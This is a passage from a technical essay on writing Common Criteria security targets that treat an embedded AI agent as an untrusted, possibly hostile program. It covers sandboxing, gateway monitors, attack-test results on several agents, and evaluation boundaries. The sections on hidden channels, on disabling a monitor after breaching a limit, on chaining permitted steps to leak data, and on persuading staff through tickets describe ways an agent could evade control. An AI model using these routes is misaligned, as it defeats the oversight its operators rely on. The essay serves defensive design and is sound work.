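A model that acts against its owner breaks the last condition. It can violate its guarantee while every other component still meets its own, and the induction fails at that point. If the model can also open a network connection that the author assumed would stay closed, it breaks the second condition too, because something other than the surroundings can then break the assumption about them.

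Requiring components to be distinct does not prevent the problem with copies. Abadi and Lamport treat this requirement as a technicality, and allow two distinct components to share a part, such as a procedure that both call. Two copies of a model could therefore count as distinct even though the same input misleads both.

The condition about definite moments is another reason to set an interval for checking that a device's components are running, even where no model is involved. Without an interval, the check is never overdue, so a monitor waiting for a report and an audit component waiting for a request could both wait forever. If the author writes "no more than one minute passes between checks", a breach occurs at a definite time and the target can specify a response.

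The order of events also matters. Abadi and Lamport first wrote their specifications as "*E* implies *M*", where *E* is the assumption about the surroundings and *M* is the component's guarantee, and later replaced this with the step-by-step version. The plain implication still counts as true if the component breaks its guarantee first and the surroundings break the assumption afterwards. A security target's claim has this weaker form. Suppose an agent gets past a limit at 02:00 and, at 02:05, switches off a monitor that the author assumed would keep running. Every assumption was true when the limit failed, but the claim still counts as true because *E* did not hold throughout.

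Abadi and Lamport point out that a component could exploit this gap only by predicting that its surroundings will misbehave. An ordinary component is unlikely to do that, but an agent that can itself break the assumption can easily predict the failure. A stronger claim can close the gap: "No forbidden command runs while the assumptions still hold, even if one of them fails later."

A security target can therefore let ordinary components depend on each other. Suppose a router has two parts. The first never accepts an unsigned command, provided the second never reveals the signing key. The second never reveals the key, provided the first never passes it an unsigned command. If both parts contain only conventional software that meets these guarantees, the argument is sound. If the developer then adds an agent to the second part, the agent might reveal the key before anything else has gone wrong.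 The developer has to move the key where the agent cannot read it and make sure the agent cannot get arbitrary commands signed there. The first part's guarantee then no longer depends on what the agent does.

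## Treating the model as an untrusted program inside the target

Assuming nothing about a model is the surest way to avoid false and circular assumptions about it. To do this, the author keeps the model inside the target, excludes it from the security functions, and names it as a threat agent. Operating systems have treated the programs they run much the same way for decades.

A suitable threat would be: "The agent's process, or any code it writes, uses every command and input available to it to read, change or disable something outside its permissions." The functional requirements set out what the agent may do, and the author has to show that the agent can do nothing else. In the notation used earlier, *F* has to rule out this threat without relying on *G*, the model's good behaviour.

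Access rules alone can't confine the agent. A rule that keeps the agent out of a folder fails if the agent can edit the rule, take over the program that applies it, or open the folder through a tool that doesn't apply it. Part 3 of the standard addresses these weaknesses in ADV_ARC, a family of assurance requirements for the security architecture.

### What the architecture requirements demand

The Joint Interpretation Library's *Security Architecture requirements (ADV_ARC)* (2021) explains how developers and evaluators should apply the family to smart cards and similar chips. The developer has to describe four things:

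- **Domain separation.** The security functions create a domain, meaning a set of resources to work with, for themselves and for each "untrusted active entity". No entity can run in another's domain.
- **Self-protection.** No external entity, and no untrusted program acting for one, can alter the security functions so that they stop meeting their requirements.
- **Non-bypassability.** The security functions always run when they should, and nobody can get around them through another interface or an undocumented path.
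- **Secure start-up.** No function of the product is available while the parts that protect it are inactive.

An agent's process fits the description of an untrusted active entity. Most of these properties belong to the design as a whole, so evaluators can't test them through an interface. The developer explains how the design achieves them, and the evaluators then search independently for vulnerabilities.

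If the architecture is sound, evaluators can judge the target's security by examining only its security functions. Otherwise they must examine everything in the target. For a product that contains a model, this difference probably determines whether an evaluation is feasible, since nobody can review a trained model line by line as they would a program.

Version 2 of the Common Criteria, which older profiles follow, treated separation and non-bypassability as functional requirements, FPT_SEP and FPT_RVM. Version 3 moved both from Part 2 to ADV_ARC, so a security target now covers them only if its assurance requirements include ADV_ARC.1. The basic description of interfaces in the network device profile is no substitute. The Joint Interpretation Library quotes version 3, and ISO (2022) lists a 2026 draft of Part 3, so authors should check the wording in the edition that applies.

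### An agent with files, a network route and credentials

Suppose a maintenance product runs on a customer's server. Its agent has a working folder, a network route to the company's ticket system, and tools that log in to databases. The security functions are a gateway that checks every tool call, a credential store, and an audit log, which all run in processes separate from the agent.

| Resource | Separation | Self-protection | Non-bypassability |
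|---|---|---|---|
| Files | The agent reads and writes only its working folder | The agent cannot change the gateway's program, its rules or the log | No tool opens files for the agent without the same check |
| Network route | Agents working for different users cannot use each other's connections | The agent cannot change the list of permitted addresses | All traffic, including name lookups, passes through the gateway |
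| Tool credentials | One user's credentials never serve another user's task | The agent cannot read or replace stored credentials | The agent has no login of its own that the databases would accept |

The Joint Interpretation Library distinguishes between allocating resources and using them. Functional requirements, such as those for access control, govern which resources an entity receives, but the security functions do not control what the entity does with them inside its own domain. A requirement is therefore missing if the agent's domain contains a resource that no functional requirement governs. Temporary folders, shared memory and the memory of the graphics processor that runs the model are easy to overlook.

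The model's context, the text it is currently working on, also belongs to the agent's domain. The security functions can control what enters the context but can't keep two users' data apart once both are in it. The product therefore needs a separate context for each user, along with separate session files and working folders.

Many agents keep their passwords in a settings file or in environment variables. An agent that can read a database password may be able to log in directly and bypass the gateway's checks. It is safer for the gateway to fetch the password from the secrets store, log in itself, and return only the result to the agent.

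Smart card developers have to list the interfaces outside the security functions and explain why none of them can be used to bypass those functions. For an agent's network access, this list should include name lookups, software package services, debugging interfaces, and any tool that opens links for the agent. The gateway also has to read requests the agent writes, so a malformed request that crashes or takes control of the gateway is an attack on self-protection.

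The agent must not start until the gateway has loaded its rules and the log is recording, and it must stop if either the gateway or the log stops. Both requirements also apply after an update and in any recovery mode.

### How existing profiles handle hostile programs

The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the US evaluation scheme, already includes a hostile program among the threats in its *Protection Profile for Application Software* (2025). Under T.LOCAL_ATTACK, an attacker acts through unprivileged software on the same computer, for example by giving the application malformed files. Smart cards and virtual network devices face comparable threats, but responsibility for stopping them is assigned differently.

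| Product | Hostile program | What has to stop it | What the author still relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application software (NIAP) | Unprivileged software on the same computer | The application | A trustworthy platform, and administrators and users who are not hostile |
| Smart card (Joint Interpretation Library) | An untrusted program on the card | Separate domains, which the evaluators examine | For an application evaluated on top of a card platform, the platform's separation of domains |
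| Virtual network device (ND iTC) | Software in a neighbouring virtual machine | The virtualisation system | The strength of that system, unless the developer brings it inside the target |

The smart card approach suits an agent best because the evaluators examine the barrier instead of assuming it. They also assume very capable attackers who may be holding the card.

Whether NIAP's T.LOCAL_ATTACK threat covers an agent depends on how the developer packages the agent. The threat covers the agent if it is a separate, unprivileged program that uses the application. If the agent comes in the application's installation package, NIAP counts it as part of the target. T.LOCAL_ATTACK then no longer clearly applies, because it describes an attack from another program rather than from part of the application itself.

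Under NIAP's A.PROPER_USER assumption, the user of the application is not wilfully negligent or hostile, and there is no exception for software that acts under the user's account. If an agent operates the application in somebody's name, a reader could take the assumption to cover the agent, which would implicitly reintroduce *G*. An author who is free to change the wording should add: "This assumption covers people only. Software acting under a user's account, including the agent, may be hostile."

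NIAP, like ND iTC, requires exact conformance, so a developer who claims conformance to this profile can't make the addition and has to keep the agent from operating the application as a user.

### What tests of current agents found

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare the language model to an untrusted user of an operating system. The agent's runtime, the software that carries out its tool calls, corresponds to the kernel and should enforce its policies even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. They assume the attacker knows the source code and can send the agent messages or plant material for it to read, but has no direct access to the machine. They also assume that the procedure for linking a user's chat account to the agent is secure.

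They tried 16 attacks on four open-source agents, mostly with the recommended default settings and an open-weight model from the Qwen family. They checked whether each attack worked by monitoring the operating system for events such as writes to protected files. An attack counted as successful if it worked once in up to three attempts.

| Agent | Succeeded | Failed | Did not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
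| OpenClaw, the original general-purpose agent | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a container | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw, built with security as a priority | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot, built to be small | 7 | 8 | 1 |

All four agents revealed one user's data to another user, and all four sent messages to outsiders at an attacker's request. Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate isolation of contexts in any of them. Trusted and untrusted data share one context, so the output of one tool can influence how the agent uses the next.

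Sandboxing, which restricts a program to a limited view of the system, worked better. Nanobot stopped all five attacks in this group, which included stealing credentials and rewriting the agent's own code. IronClaw and NemoClaw each let one through because of small mistakes. These results suggest that ordinary confinement works on agents, but that evaluators have to check it for gaps.

The researchers repeated the attacks with other models. With GPT-5.5, the number of successful attacks fell from 16 to 5 on OpenClaw, but only from 7 to 6 on IronClaw. The runtimes had not changed, so the improvement came from the model, which was less likely to cooperate with the attacks. If a security target names the model as a threat agent, its author can't count the model's refusals as protection. The lower counts may also overstate the improvement, because the researchers made little effort to adapt the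 attacks to the new models.

A runtime that acts as the kernel has to be reliable itself. OpenClaw accumulated more than 100 published vulnerabilities in about five months, five of them critical. Confining the model does little good if it can exploit flaws like these in the runtime, so the security functions should be small and exclude most of the runtime.

### What a monitor can guarantee

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, prove a result that holds for any model. They consider agents that test websites for weaknesses and therefore have to attack some systems but not others. The operator writes a contract *C*, and a monitor checks each action the agent proposes against it. The monitor allows the action only if

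- its target is within the permitted scope,
- the contract allows this kind of action,
- the contract does not also forbid it,
- its cost, added to the cost of all earlier actions, stays within the budget, and
- any information it is declared to disclose goes to a permitted recipient.

The theorem is that the sequence of actions the monitor allows satisfies *C*, whatever sequence the agent proposes. The proof is by induction. An empty history satisfies the contract. If the history so far satisfies it, a refused action leaves the history unchanged, and an allowed action extends it only after passing all five checks. The proof does not depend on the model's behaviour. The researchers verified it with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

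In their example, the contract allows 10,000 read-only requests to the subdomains of one website. A page on that site contains hidden instructions for the agent to send its findings to an attacker's server. The monitor blocks the request because that server is out of scope, regardless of why the agent made it.

The theorem holds only if the monitor receives every relevant action, correctly described, before the action takes effect. David and colleagues call this the Effect Observability Assumption. It is largely the non-bypassability property, so in a security target with the monitor inside the boundary, it would be a property that the developer has to demonstrate and the evaluators have to examine, not an assumption about the environment.

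This also affects where the monitor should run. A monitor in the operating system kernel can detect which server the agent contacts, but encryption hides whether the request reads data or submits it. If a contract distinguishes the two, the tool or proxy that builds the request needs to check it before encryption. David and colleagues report no tests of a working system, so their result supports the approach's logic but not any particular product.

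### A design that removes general-purpose commands

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a stronger attacker, who can run any code inside the agent's process. Before the process starts, a declaration called a manifest lists the documents, network addresses and tools that the task needs, and the system creates an interface containing only those operations. If the manifest doesn't include the network, the process has no network functions to call.

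The process has no general commands for opening files or starting programs. A gateway outside the process holds all passwords and keys, communicates with external services, and accepts only structured requests such as "fetch this record". Another layer checks each request against the manifest.

Zhao and colleagues assume that hardware isolation works, that the small kernel beneath everything is trustworthy, and that the cryptography is secure. They also assume that manifests, policies and human approvals come from a trusted source. In a security target, the kernel and the checking layers would be security functions, and hardware outside the boundary would need an environment objective. AgenticOS is a conceptual design, and the researchers report no implementation or measurements.

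### Harm within the agent's permissions

An agent that can't leave its domain can still do damage inside it. For example, an agent allowed to edit reports can put errors in them, and one allowed to restart services can do so when a restart would cause the most harm.

Individually permitted steps can also combine to do something nobody intended to permit. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that fetches internal data, has a model summarise it, writes the summary into a document and uploads the document. Each step passes its own check, but together they can leak confidential data outside the company.

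One proposal is to label data by its source and check the labels when data leaves the target. This is harder with a language model than with ordinary software. Once the model has read a confidential file, the security functions can't tell which of its later words derive from that file, so they have to treat all its later output in that context as confidential. Labels would soon cover nearly everything a long-running agent produces. Running each task in a fresh context, as Pirch and colleagues suggest for add-on skills, slows this spread.

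Budgets limit the total damage, and an author can require human approval for actions that nobody can undo. For other actions, the product can keep earlier versions of files where the agent can't delete them. The author should then claim in the security target that the owner can restore the files, since the security functions can't ensure that the agent's edits are correct.

### Hidden channels

An agent can also pass information to an outsider through features of its actions that the security functions don't check. The monitor that David and colleagues describe checks the server and the type of each request, but not the rest of the address. An agent that hid 100 bytes in each address could pass a megabyte to a permitted server within the budget of 10,000 requests. In their example, the permitted server is the website under test, which may be hostile.

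A stricter gateway can require addresses to follow a fixed pattern, but other channels remain. Zhao and colleagues list the timing of requests, the size of outputs, the choice of whether to make a request, and the choice between equally acceptable wordings. To narrow these channels, they suggest sending requests only in fixed time windows, padding outputs to a standard size, using templates, and limiting the rate.

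Even if message times and sizes are fixed, an agent that decides once a minute whether to send a message can convey one bit a minute, enough to convey a 256-bit key in a little over four hours. If the agent can also choose among eight equally good wordings, each message can convey three more bits. Zhao and colleagues do not claim to eliminate such channels.

How much this matters depends on what the security target claims. The Joint Interpretation Library gives the example of a function that computes a message authentication code. The function must not leak its key, but whether it must also conceal the message depends on the security objective. The same reasoning applies to an agent. An author can easily support the claim that the agent never reveals the database password if the password never enters the agent's domain. But the agent does read customer records, so a claim that it reveals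 nothing from them is probably impossible to support, and the author should replace it with a maximum leak rate or drop it.

### The people who read the output

Confinement doesn't stop the agent from using a ticket to get an engineer to change a firewall rule, as in the earlier example, because writing tickets is a permitted action. A monitor can't detect the purpose of the text, and David and colleagues exclude both intent and message content from their guarantee.

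Templates help when the output is simple. An agent that reports on disk space needs only a few numbers and a choice of three or four categories, which leave little room for persuasion. Explaining the cause of an outage requires free text. The product can label that text as the agent's own and show the measurements it refers to alongside it, taken directly from the servers.

Zhao and colleagues make human approval a built-in operation that stops the agent and records who approved what. Pirch and colleagues warn that users tend to grant more access than necessary. The measures for approvers described earlier also apply here, but only to requests for approval. Nothing in the product stops an engineer who is convinced by the agent's explanation and later changes the firewall from a different account.

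The security target has to keep an assumption about people who read the agent's output, such as "Staff do not change security settings on the agent's advice without confirming the facts from a source the agent cannot alter." The model can try to make this assumption false, so the author should treat it as a weak point and state who confirms the facts.

### The loss of usefulness

Narrow permissions make an agent less useful. Four of the 16 attacks did not apply to IronClaw, and Pirch and colleagues attribute this partly to its having fewer features. Existing software can't run unmodified inside the AgenticOS process, and each request passes through several layers, which takes time. An agent that tests websites may fail to load pages properly because they use scripts from servers that the contract doesn't list.

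An agent that keeps failing is also a security problem, because its owners will widen its permissions until it works and may end up granting nearly everything. The functional requirements would still hold, but they would no longer protect much.

A better solution is for the product's evaluated configuration to define the widest permissions that an owner may grant, and for the owner to narrow them for each task. David and colleagues prove that if contract *C*′ is at least as strict as contract *C* in every respect and measures costs and disclosures in the same way, any sequence of actions that satisfies *C*′ also satisfies *C*. An owner can therefore tighten the limits without leaving the range that the evaluators examined.

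The theorem covers one contract at a time, but an agent may have many tasks. If Monday's task lets it read customer records and Tuesday's lets it send email, it could save records on Monday and email them out on Tuesday. The product should clear the agent's memory and working folder between tasks. If the agent needs to remember things from one task to the next, the author has to assess the permissions of all its tasks together.

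### When the model is a security function

Treating the model as an untrusted program doesn't work if a security functional requirement depends on the model's output, because the model is then part of the security functions, and they can't protect themselves from one of their own parts. For example, running a model that approves commands in a separate domain can keep it from editing the rules, but not from giving the wrong answer.

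A security requirement can come to depend on the model's honesty without anyone planning it. The monitor that David and colleagues describe checks only declared disclosures, so this happens if the agent itself declares whether a message contains confidential data. To avoid this, the tool or gateway has to label the data based on its source.

Manifests have the same weakness. In AgenticOS, the agent submits the manifest before starting, yet Zhao and colleagues assume that manifests come from a trusted source. Both can be true only if someone other than the agent approves each manifest. Without that approval, the agent sets its own limits, and the security argument is circular.

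Zhao and colleagues use the layer that compares requests with the manifest to recognise intent. The layer can do this with fixed rules if requests are structured, but a developer who used a language model to interpret the requests would put a model back among the security functions.

David and colleagues avoid this by using two layers. The first examines the meaning of requests, may use methods that an attacker can fool, and carries no guarantee. The second applies fixed checks, and the theorem depends only on this layer. A model that serves only as an extra precaution belongs in the first layer, where it may catch some attacks early.

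Some products exist to provide a judgement that only a model can make, such as whether an email is fraudulent. Confinement can restrict such a model to giving that judgement, but it can't ensure that the judgement is correct.

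## Moving the boundary outward to cover the surroundings

An agent's confinement often depends on parts outside the target, such as the virtualisation system beneath it, the firewall in front of it and the server that keeps its logs. An author who leaves these parts outside has to assume that they work. The author can instead move them inside the boundary, state what each must do, and have evaluators test whether it does.

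Part 1 of the Common Criteria (2022) allows very large targets, such as a local network with all its terminals, servers, network equipment and software.

### Parts worth bringing inside

| Part | Assumption it replaces | Test from the agent's account | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtualisation system | The virtual machine confines the agent | Run attack code in the agent's virtual machine | The hardware and firmware underneath |
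| Network filter | The agent reaches only listed services | Request other addresses, directly and through each listed service | The listed services |
| Credential store | The agent cannot obtain stored passwords | Ask for them, and search the agent's memory and files for copies | Whoever holds the recovery key |
| Audit server | The records stay complete | Try to alter, delete or flood them | The people who read them |
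| Management console | Only people change the settings | Try to log in, reuse a person's session or edit a stored template | The computers people log in from |
| Test harness (software that gives a model tasks and scores the results) | The model can neither leave the test nor change its score | Try both | The staff who configure it |

Every row still leaves something outside, so an author who widens the target needs a rule for when to stop.

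### One virtual router, two boundaries

The network device profile offers a small precedent, because ND iTC lets developers have a virtual router evaluated in either of two configurations.

| | Virtual device alone | Virtual device evaluated as a physical one |
|---|---|---|
| Virtualisation system | In the environment; the developer names compatible versions | In the target; it must meet the relevant requirements |
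| Hardware | In the environment; the developer states minimum requirements | In the target; evaluators test each model unless the developer can show that they are equivalent |
| Other virtual machines | Allowed; the author assumes that the virtualisation system isolates them | None that do anything other than network device work |
| Devices per machine | No limit | One, except for parts of the same distributed device |

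The first certificate covers the router's software, provided that the virtualisation system isolates it. The second also covers the virtualisation system wherever the profile's requirements apply to it. According to ND iTC, one way to meet those requirements is to treat the virtualisation system's administrators as Security Administrators. The profile still assumes that Security Administrators are trustworthy, so an agent in that role would be as much of a problem as before.

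ND iTC excludes hostile neighbours in the second configuration, but this doesn't protect against an agent inside the router itself. The profile doesn't appear to require that the virtualisation system withstand software in the router's own virtual machine, and it doesn't include ADV_ARC. A developer could therefore move the virtualisation system inside the boundary, drop the assumption that it confines the agent, and never have anyone test whether it does. Moving a part inside the boundary helps only if the author also replaces the lost assumption with a requirement.

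Exact conformance prevents the developer from adding that requirement here. A separate evaluation of the virtualisation system could cover it, since NIAP's *Protection Profile for Virtualization* requires isolating the virtual machine manager from its guests and separating management networks from operational ones.

ND iTC also says that a management console belongs in the target only if the device can't meet the requirements without it. If that console also manages another product, such as a firewall, the profile doesn't support the arrangement. A company that uses one AI console for all its equipment could easily be in this position.

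### A profile for the machine underneath

In NIAP's *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2026), the target is a server, desktop or laptop, including its processors, graphics processors, storage and firmware. On a server it also includes the management controller, a separate component through which administrators update the firmware. The target excludes operating systems, virtualisation systems and applications, which the profile calls "tenant software".

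T.TENANT_BASED_ATTACK describes an attacker who runs software on the machine and tries to read or change the firmware. An agent that had escaped from its virtual machine would be in the same position, so passing the evaluation gives some evidence that the layer below the operating system would withstand such an agent. It provides little evidence that one virtual machine is safe from another, because NIAP puts direct attacks between tenants out of scope.

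NIAP also treats physical protection as an assumption for some servers and a requirement for others. The author relies on the building when the server is in a physically secure data centre, but adds requirements for physical protection in the server itself when the server has enhanced security requirements.

### Why the NSA withdrew its separation kernel profile

A separation kernel divides a computer into partitions and lets information pass between them only along routes listed in its configuration. NSA's *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (2007) placed the kernel and its hardware inside the target and named malicious programs in the partitions as attackers. NSA took assurance requirements from the two highest levels, EAL6 and EAL7, and added some of its own, including penetration tests by the agency. *Assurance Considerations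 for a Highly Robust TOE* (Nguyen, Irvine and colleagues, 2007) reports that the profile needed new requirements to resolve problems with assurance for the hardware.

This profile would have suited an untrusted agent in its own partition well, but NSA withdrew it in 2011. NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* attributes the withdrawal to difficulties with assurance maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity when evaluators applied the profile to complex commodity platforms.

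Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020) reports a disagreement between two competing vendors about how much the withdrawal matters. Markus Jastroch of SYSGO said that, at high assurance levels, security depends heavily on where a system is deployed, which evaluators can't take into account. He added that, as far as SYSGO knew, nobody had maintained the certificates issued under the profile. Richard Jaenicke of Green Hills, which sells the only operating system certified to the profile, replied that no vulnerabilities had been published for that product and that the company works with customers to address new threats.

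NSA still called separation kernels a sound design choice for security-critical systems. But it stopped supporting certification of operating systems in general and focused instead on the assurance argument for a whole system in its context.

The withdrawal is therefore evidence against certifying a wide boundary on general-purpose hardware, but not against isolation. A developer who sells a sealed appliance with fixed hardware would avoid some of these difficulties. An owner who has a single installation evaluated would too, because the owner knows which network and servers it uses. But a developer who sells software to many customers can't bring their networks inside the boundary.

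### Three methods for larger wholes

Few developers make every part they want to include. The standard has two methods for reusing earlier evaluations of other companies' products, and a third for examining parts of one target to different depths.

| Method | What it covers | Evidence needed | Strongest attacker covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite evaluation | An evaluated base and the new layer on top of it | The base's security target, guidance and certification report, plus a report on the attacks that its evaluators tried | High, the top rating |
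| Composed evaluation | Two products that laboratories evaluate separately, one relying on the other | Results of both evaluations, a description of how the products interact, and design information that increases with the level | Enhanced-Basic, two ratings lower |
| Multi-assurance evaluation | One target whose parts need different depths of examination | A set of protection profiles that specifies the depth for each part | Depends on the requirements for each part |

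Composite evaluation is common for smart cards, where the chip is the base. The base's developer decides whether the laboratory evaluating the new layer may see the attack report, which describes the result of each attack and the remaining weaknesses the new layer must avoid. The base needs at least the assurance level claimed for the whole product, and the new layer may rely only on functions that the base's evaluation covered.

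The method assumes that the upper layer doesn't modify the base. If the upper layer contains an agent, the model might do so, so the base's evaluators should already have attacked the base with hostile software running on top of it. The upper layer must also depend on the base, but not the reverse. If the agent administers the virtualisation system, the two layers depend on each other and the method no longer applies.

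In a composite evaluation, if the product includes software outside the target, CCMB requires evaluators to determine that this software doesn't interfere with the evaluated upper layer, either directly or through the base. This rule is particularly useful for agents, because a developer who evaluates a gateway on top of a virtualisation system and leaves the agent out of the target would still have to show that the agent can't interfere with the gateway. The developer would have to base that argument on separation between the gateway and the agent.

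Composed evaluation requires less cooperation. Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022) defines three packages of requirements for it, CAP-A to CAP-C. CAP-A needs design information and test results from the developer of the upper product but no involvement from the base's developer. The method stops at Enhanced-Basic attack potential because evaluators see too little of the design to search for harder attacks. That level is probably too low for a model that can find new vulnerabilities.

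Part 5 also covers the cheaper option of installing an evaluated product on an evaluated platform. This can satisfy the assumptions about the platform, but it gives no formal assurance about how the two interact or whether combining them creates new vulnerabilities.

Multi-assurance evaluation would let a developer have the gateway examined in depth and the management console less closely. The developer can't choose the depths freely, though, because the security target has to conform to a multi-assurance PP-Configuration, a combination of protection profiles that evaluators have checked for consistency. Someone would first have to write suitable profiles, and NIAP doesn't allow its platform profile to be combined with any other.

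The approach may also save only a modest amount of work. If the gateway needs a moderately demanding vulnerability analysis, CCMB's rules require a design description that covers every subsystem of the target, including those that need less assurance.

The standard has no ready method for two other arrangements common in agent products. In one, two products call each other over a network, as an agent's software and a supplier's model do. In the other, one component is embedded in another without separation, as when a developer loads a language model into the gateway's own process. CCMB warns that components embedded this way may bypass or modify each other's security functions.

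### When a supplier withholds the evidence

Composite and composed evaluation both rely on earlier evaluations of components. A supplier whose model has never been evaluated has no such results to share, even if it wants to cooperate.

One option is EAL1, the lowest assurance level, which Part 5 says a combined target can reach with publicly available information. But EAL1 doesn't include ADV_ARC, so the evaluators would check that the product works as its documents describe without examining whether its parts are separated. EAL1 is therefore of little use against a hostile agent.

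If the developer runs an open model on its own servers, the laboratory gets the model's files but no design document that explains what the model will do. It is usually better to treat the model as untrusted, whether or not it is open.

A refusal from the maker of a virtualisation system or credential store is easier to deal with. The developer can choose another product, accept the lower ceiling of a composed evaluation, or change the design so that less depends on the missing evidence. For example, if a storage provider won't share any evidence, the target can encrypt and sign its records before sending them. The provider could still lose or delete the records, but it couldn't read them, and any changes it made would be detectable.

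### Where to stop

However far out the boundary goes, something remains outside. The virtualisation system relies on the hardware, the hardware relies on the factory, and the factory relies on its staff. A workable rule is to stop when every remaining assumption concerns a fact that

- the model cannot alter, and
- does not depend on how the model behaves.

The separation kernel profile shows why both conditions are necessary. NSA assumes that if the kernel has hidden channels, trust in the programs running on it, given what they can access, outweighs the risk that they will use those channels. An agent may be unable to alter the hardware that creates such a channel, so the first condition can be met. The second is not met because the assumption holds only if the agent chooses not to use the channel, which makes it circular when the agent itself is the threat.

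Applying the rule to other assumptions from the two profiles gives mixed results.

| Assumption | Does it pass? | What the author can do |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with unrestricted access across security levels are trustworthy (NSA) | Not if the agent is one of them | Limit the agent to one level |
| A trained, trusted person writes the kernel's configuration (NSA) | Only if the agent has no part in it | Have people write it and check it without the agent |
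| Platform administrators are trustworthy (NIAP) | Not if the agent can use the management controller | Keep the assumption for people and block the agent's access |
| The people who develop and build the platform are not hostile (NIAP) | Not if they use the same model to write firmware | Ask the manufacturer how it reviews the model's code |
| The manufacturer's main signing key is secure (NIAP) | Yes, unless the model can reach the manufacturer's signing system | Confirm this with the manufacturer |
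| The hardware arrives uncompromised (NIAP) | Usually | Keep it |

The fourth row is easy to miss because the model that could break the assumption runs at another company. As with circular assumptions, the author should count all copies of a model as one.

The rule lets the author leave something outside the target by cutting the model's path to it, which is often less work than bringing it inside. Suppose the agent can reach the audit server over the company network. The author could bring the whole server inside, or have the gateway block every connection from the agent to the server and send the records itself. In the second design, the server can stay outside as long as the agent has no other route to it or to the people who run it. The gateway has to be inside, because otherwise the author has only replaced an assumption about the server with one about the gateway.

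After this, the remaining assumptions usually concern the hardware, the premises and a few named people, and each still needs careful wording. Hardware can leak information, and NIAP's platform profile includes the threat of an attacker who learns about other tenants from the physical effects of the machine's operation. The named people need sources of information that the agent can't influence.

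A reasonable objection is that "cannot alter" depends on the model's skill. A barrier that stops this year's model may not stop next year's, so an assumption that passes today could fail after an upgrade. The author should therefore state how capable an attacker the barriers must withstand, and apply the rule again whenever the product gets a new model.

An assumption that passes the rule can still be false; for example, a burglar could break into the server room. But its truth depends no more on the product's behaviour than it would if the product were a router.

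### What a wider boundary costs

A larger target takes more testing. If a virtual router runs on three virtualisation systems and four server models, all inside the target, evaluators may have to test 12 combinations. ND iTC lets developers argue that some combinations are equivalent, but they must support the argument.

A wider boundary also divides the evaluators' time among more parts. Suppose a developer can pay for 120 days of laboratory work. A gateway evaluated alone gets all 120. If the target has six parts of similar size, each gets 20 days, or fewer if the evaluators also examine how the parts in each of the 15 possible pairs might affect one another.

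Updates then quickly make the product in use differ from the certified one. The certificate applies to identified versions, but if each of the six parts is updated monthly, the product changes 72 times a year. A composite evaluation also needs an up-to-date report for every layer below. If attack methods have changed significantly since the base was evaluated, the authority may ask for a new assessment, which could happen often if AI models keep finding new kinds of attack.

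Customers may lose flexibility too. Companies often use virtual routers because these can run on the same server as other software, which ND iTC's wider configuration doesn't allow.

### A smaller target around the enforcement layer

A developer can instead shrink the target to the parts that restrain the agent, such as the gateway, the credential store and the logging function, and leave the model, the agent's runtime and the operating system outside. Evaluators can examine a small target in much more depth, and it probably changes less often. NSA applied the same reasoning inside its wide boundary when it required the separation kernel to be minimal in size and complexity.

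This boundary leaves the operating system and the network in the environment, where nobody tests them, even though they determine whether the agent can bypass the gateway. The smallest defensible target therefore contains both the gateway and whatever forces the agent to use it, unless a separate evaluation covers the latter.

Composite evaluation can combine the two approaches. The developer builds a small enforcement layer on a virtualisation system that a laboratory has already tested against hostile guests, then has both evaluated together. This is probably the best option for an agent product if the maker of the virtualisation system will release the report on attacks.

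A certificate for a small target is also easy to misread. CCMB warns that catalogues often list the product's name even though laboratories evaluated only part of it. A developer who certifies only the gateway should therefore put "gateway" in the target's name and state at the start of the security target that the model and the agent's runtime are outside the target. The same statement should list what the agent can do without the gateway checking it, such as writing text that staff will read.

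Buyers should compare the boundary again whenever a certificate is renewed. If someone finds a vulnerability in a certified product, CCMB allows the developer to fix the product or to rewrite the security target so that the vulnerability falls outside its scope.

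## Having the redrawn target evaluated

If an author drops an assumption and names the model as a threat agent, the security target may no longer conform to the protection profile that buyers ask for. How much the author can change depends on the type of conformance the profile requires.

### What each type of conformance allows

CCMB defines three types. It doesn't recognise partial conformance, so a security target either conforms to a profile or does not.

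| | Exact | Strict | Demonstrable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | Only the profile's | The profile's, plus new ones | Equivalent to the profile's, or broader |
| Assumptions | Only the profile's | The profile's, with two exceptions | Equivalent, and new ones must not weaken the profile |
| Functional requirements | The profile's, with the open choices filled in | The profile's, plus new or stronger ones | Different ones are allowed if they imply the profile's |

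Under clause 10.5.1, both strict and demonstrable conformance allow a security target to require more of the target of evaluation and less of its environment, but not the reverse. This principle therefore permits an author to bring a network filter or a credential store inside the boundary.

**Exact conformance**, which the network device and application software profiles require, is the hardest type of conformance to reconcile with a threat from the product's own model, because the threat must first be added to the profile. CCMB allows a profile to include optional requirements along with the threats they address, so the threat can be added without burdening developers whose products have no agent. A profile can also permit an add-on module that contains the threat.

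Until they do, a developer has few options. CCMB allows authors to refine a profile's requirements, which means making them more restrictive. If a profile lets only Security Administrators start an update, a developer might restrict this further to administrators whose accounts belong to people. Evaluators would then test the restriction, but the security target would still list no threat from the model. The developer should ask the evaluation authority beforehand whether it accepts this as a refinement.

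A security target could claim a second profile for AI only if that profile also required exact conformance and each profile listed the other as one that can be claimed with it. CCMB forbids mixing exact conformance with the other two conformance types.

**Strict conformance** lets the author add threats freely. The author may also omit an assumption, or part of one, if objectives for the target replace every environment objective that addresses it. The rules for omission are in clauses 10.6.1 and 10.6.2. Annex E, which explains the conformance types, gives only the general principle.

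Suppose a profile assumes that the product can reach only the company's ticket system, and supports this with two environment objectives: a firewall blocks other addresses, and staff review the firewall's rules each month. If the author moves only the firewall inside the target, the assumption stays because the staff review still addresses it. The author can drop the assumption if the review is also replaced by an objective for the target to protect the rules from unauthorised change. The security target must then explain which assumption is no longer necessary.

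An author may add an assumption only if it doesn't replace something the profile requires the target to do. If the profile requires the target to block harmful commands, the author can't add the assumption "the model issues no harmful commands". This prevents an author from reintroducing *G*, the model's good behaviour, for any threat the profile assigned to the target.

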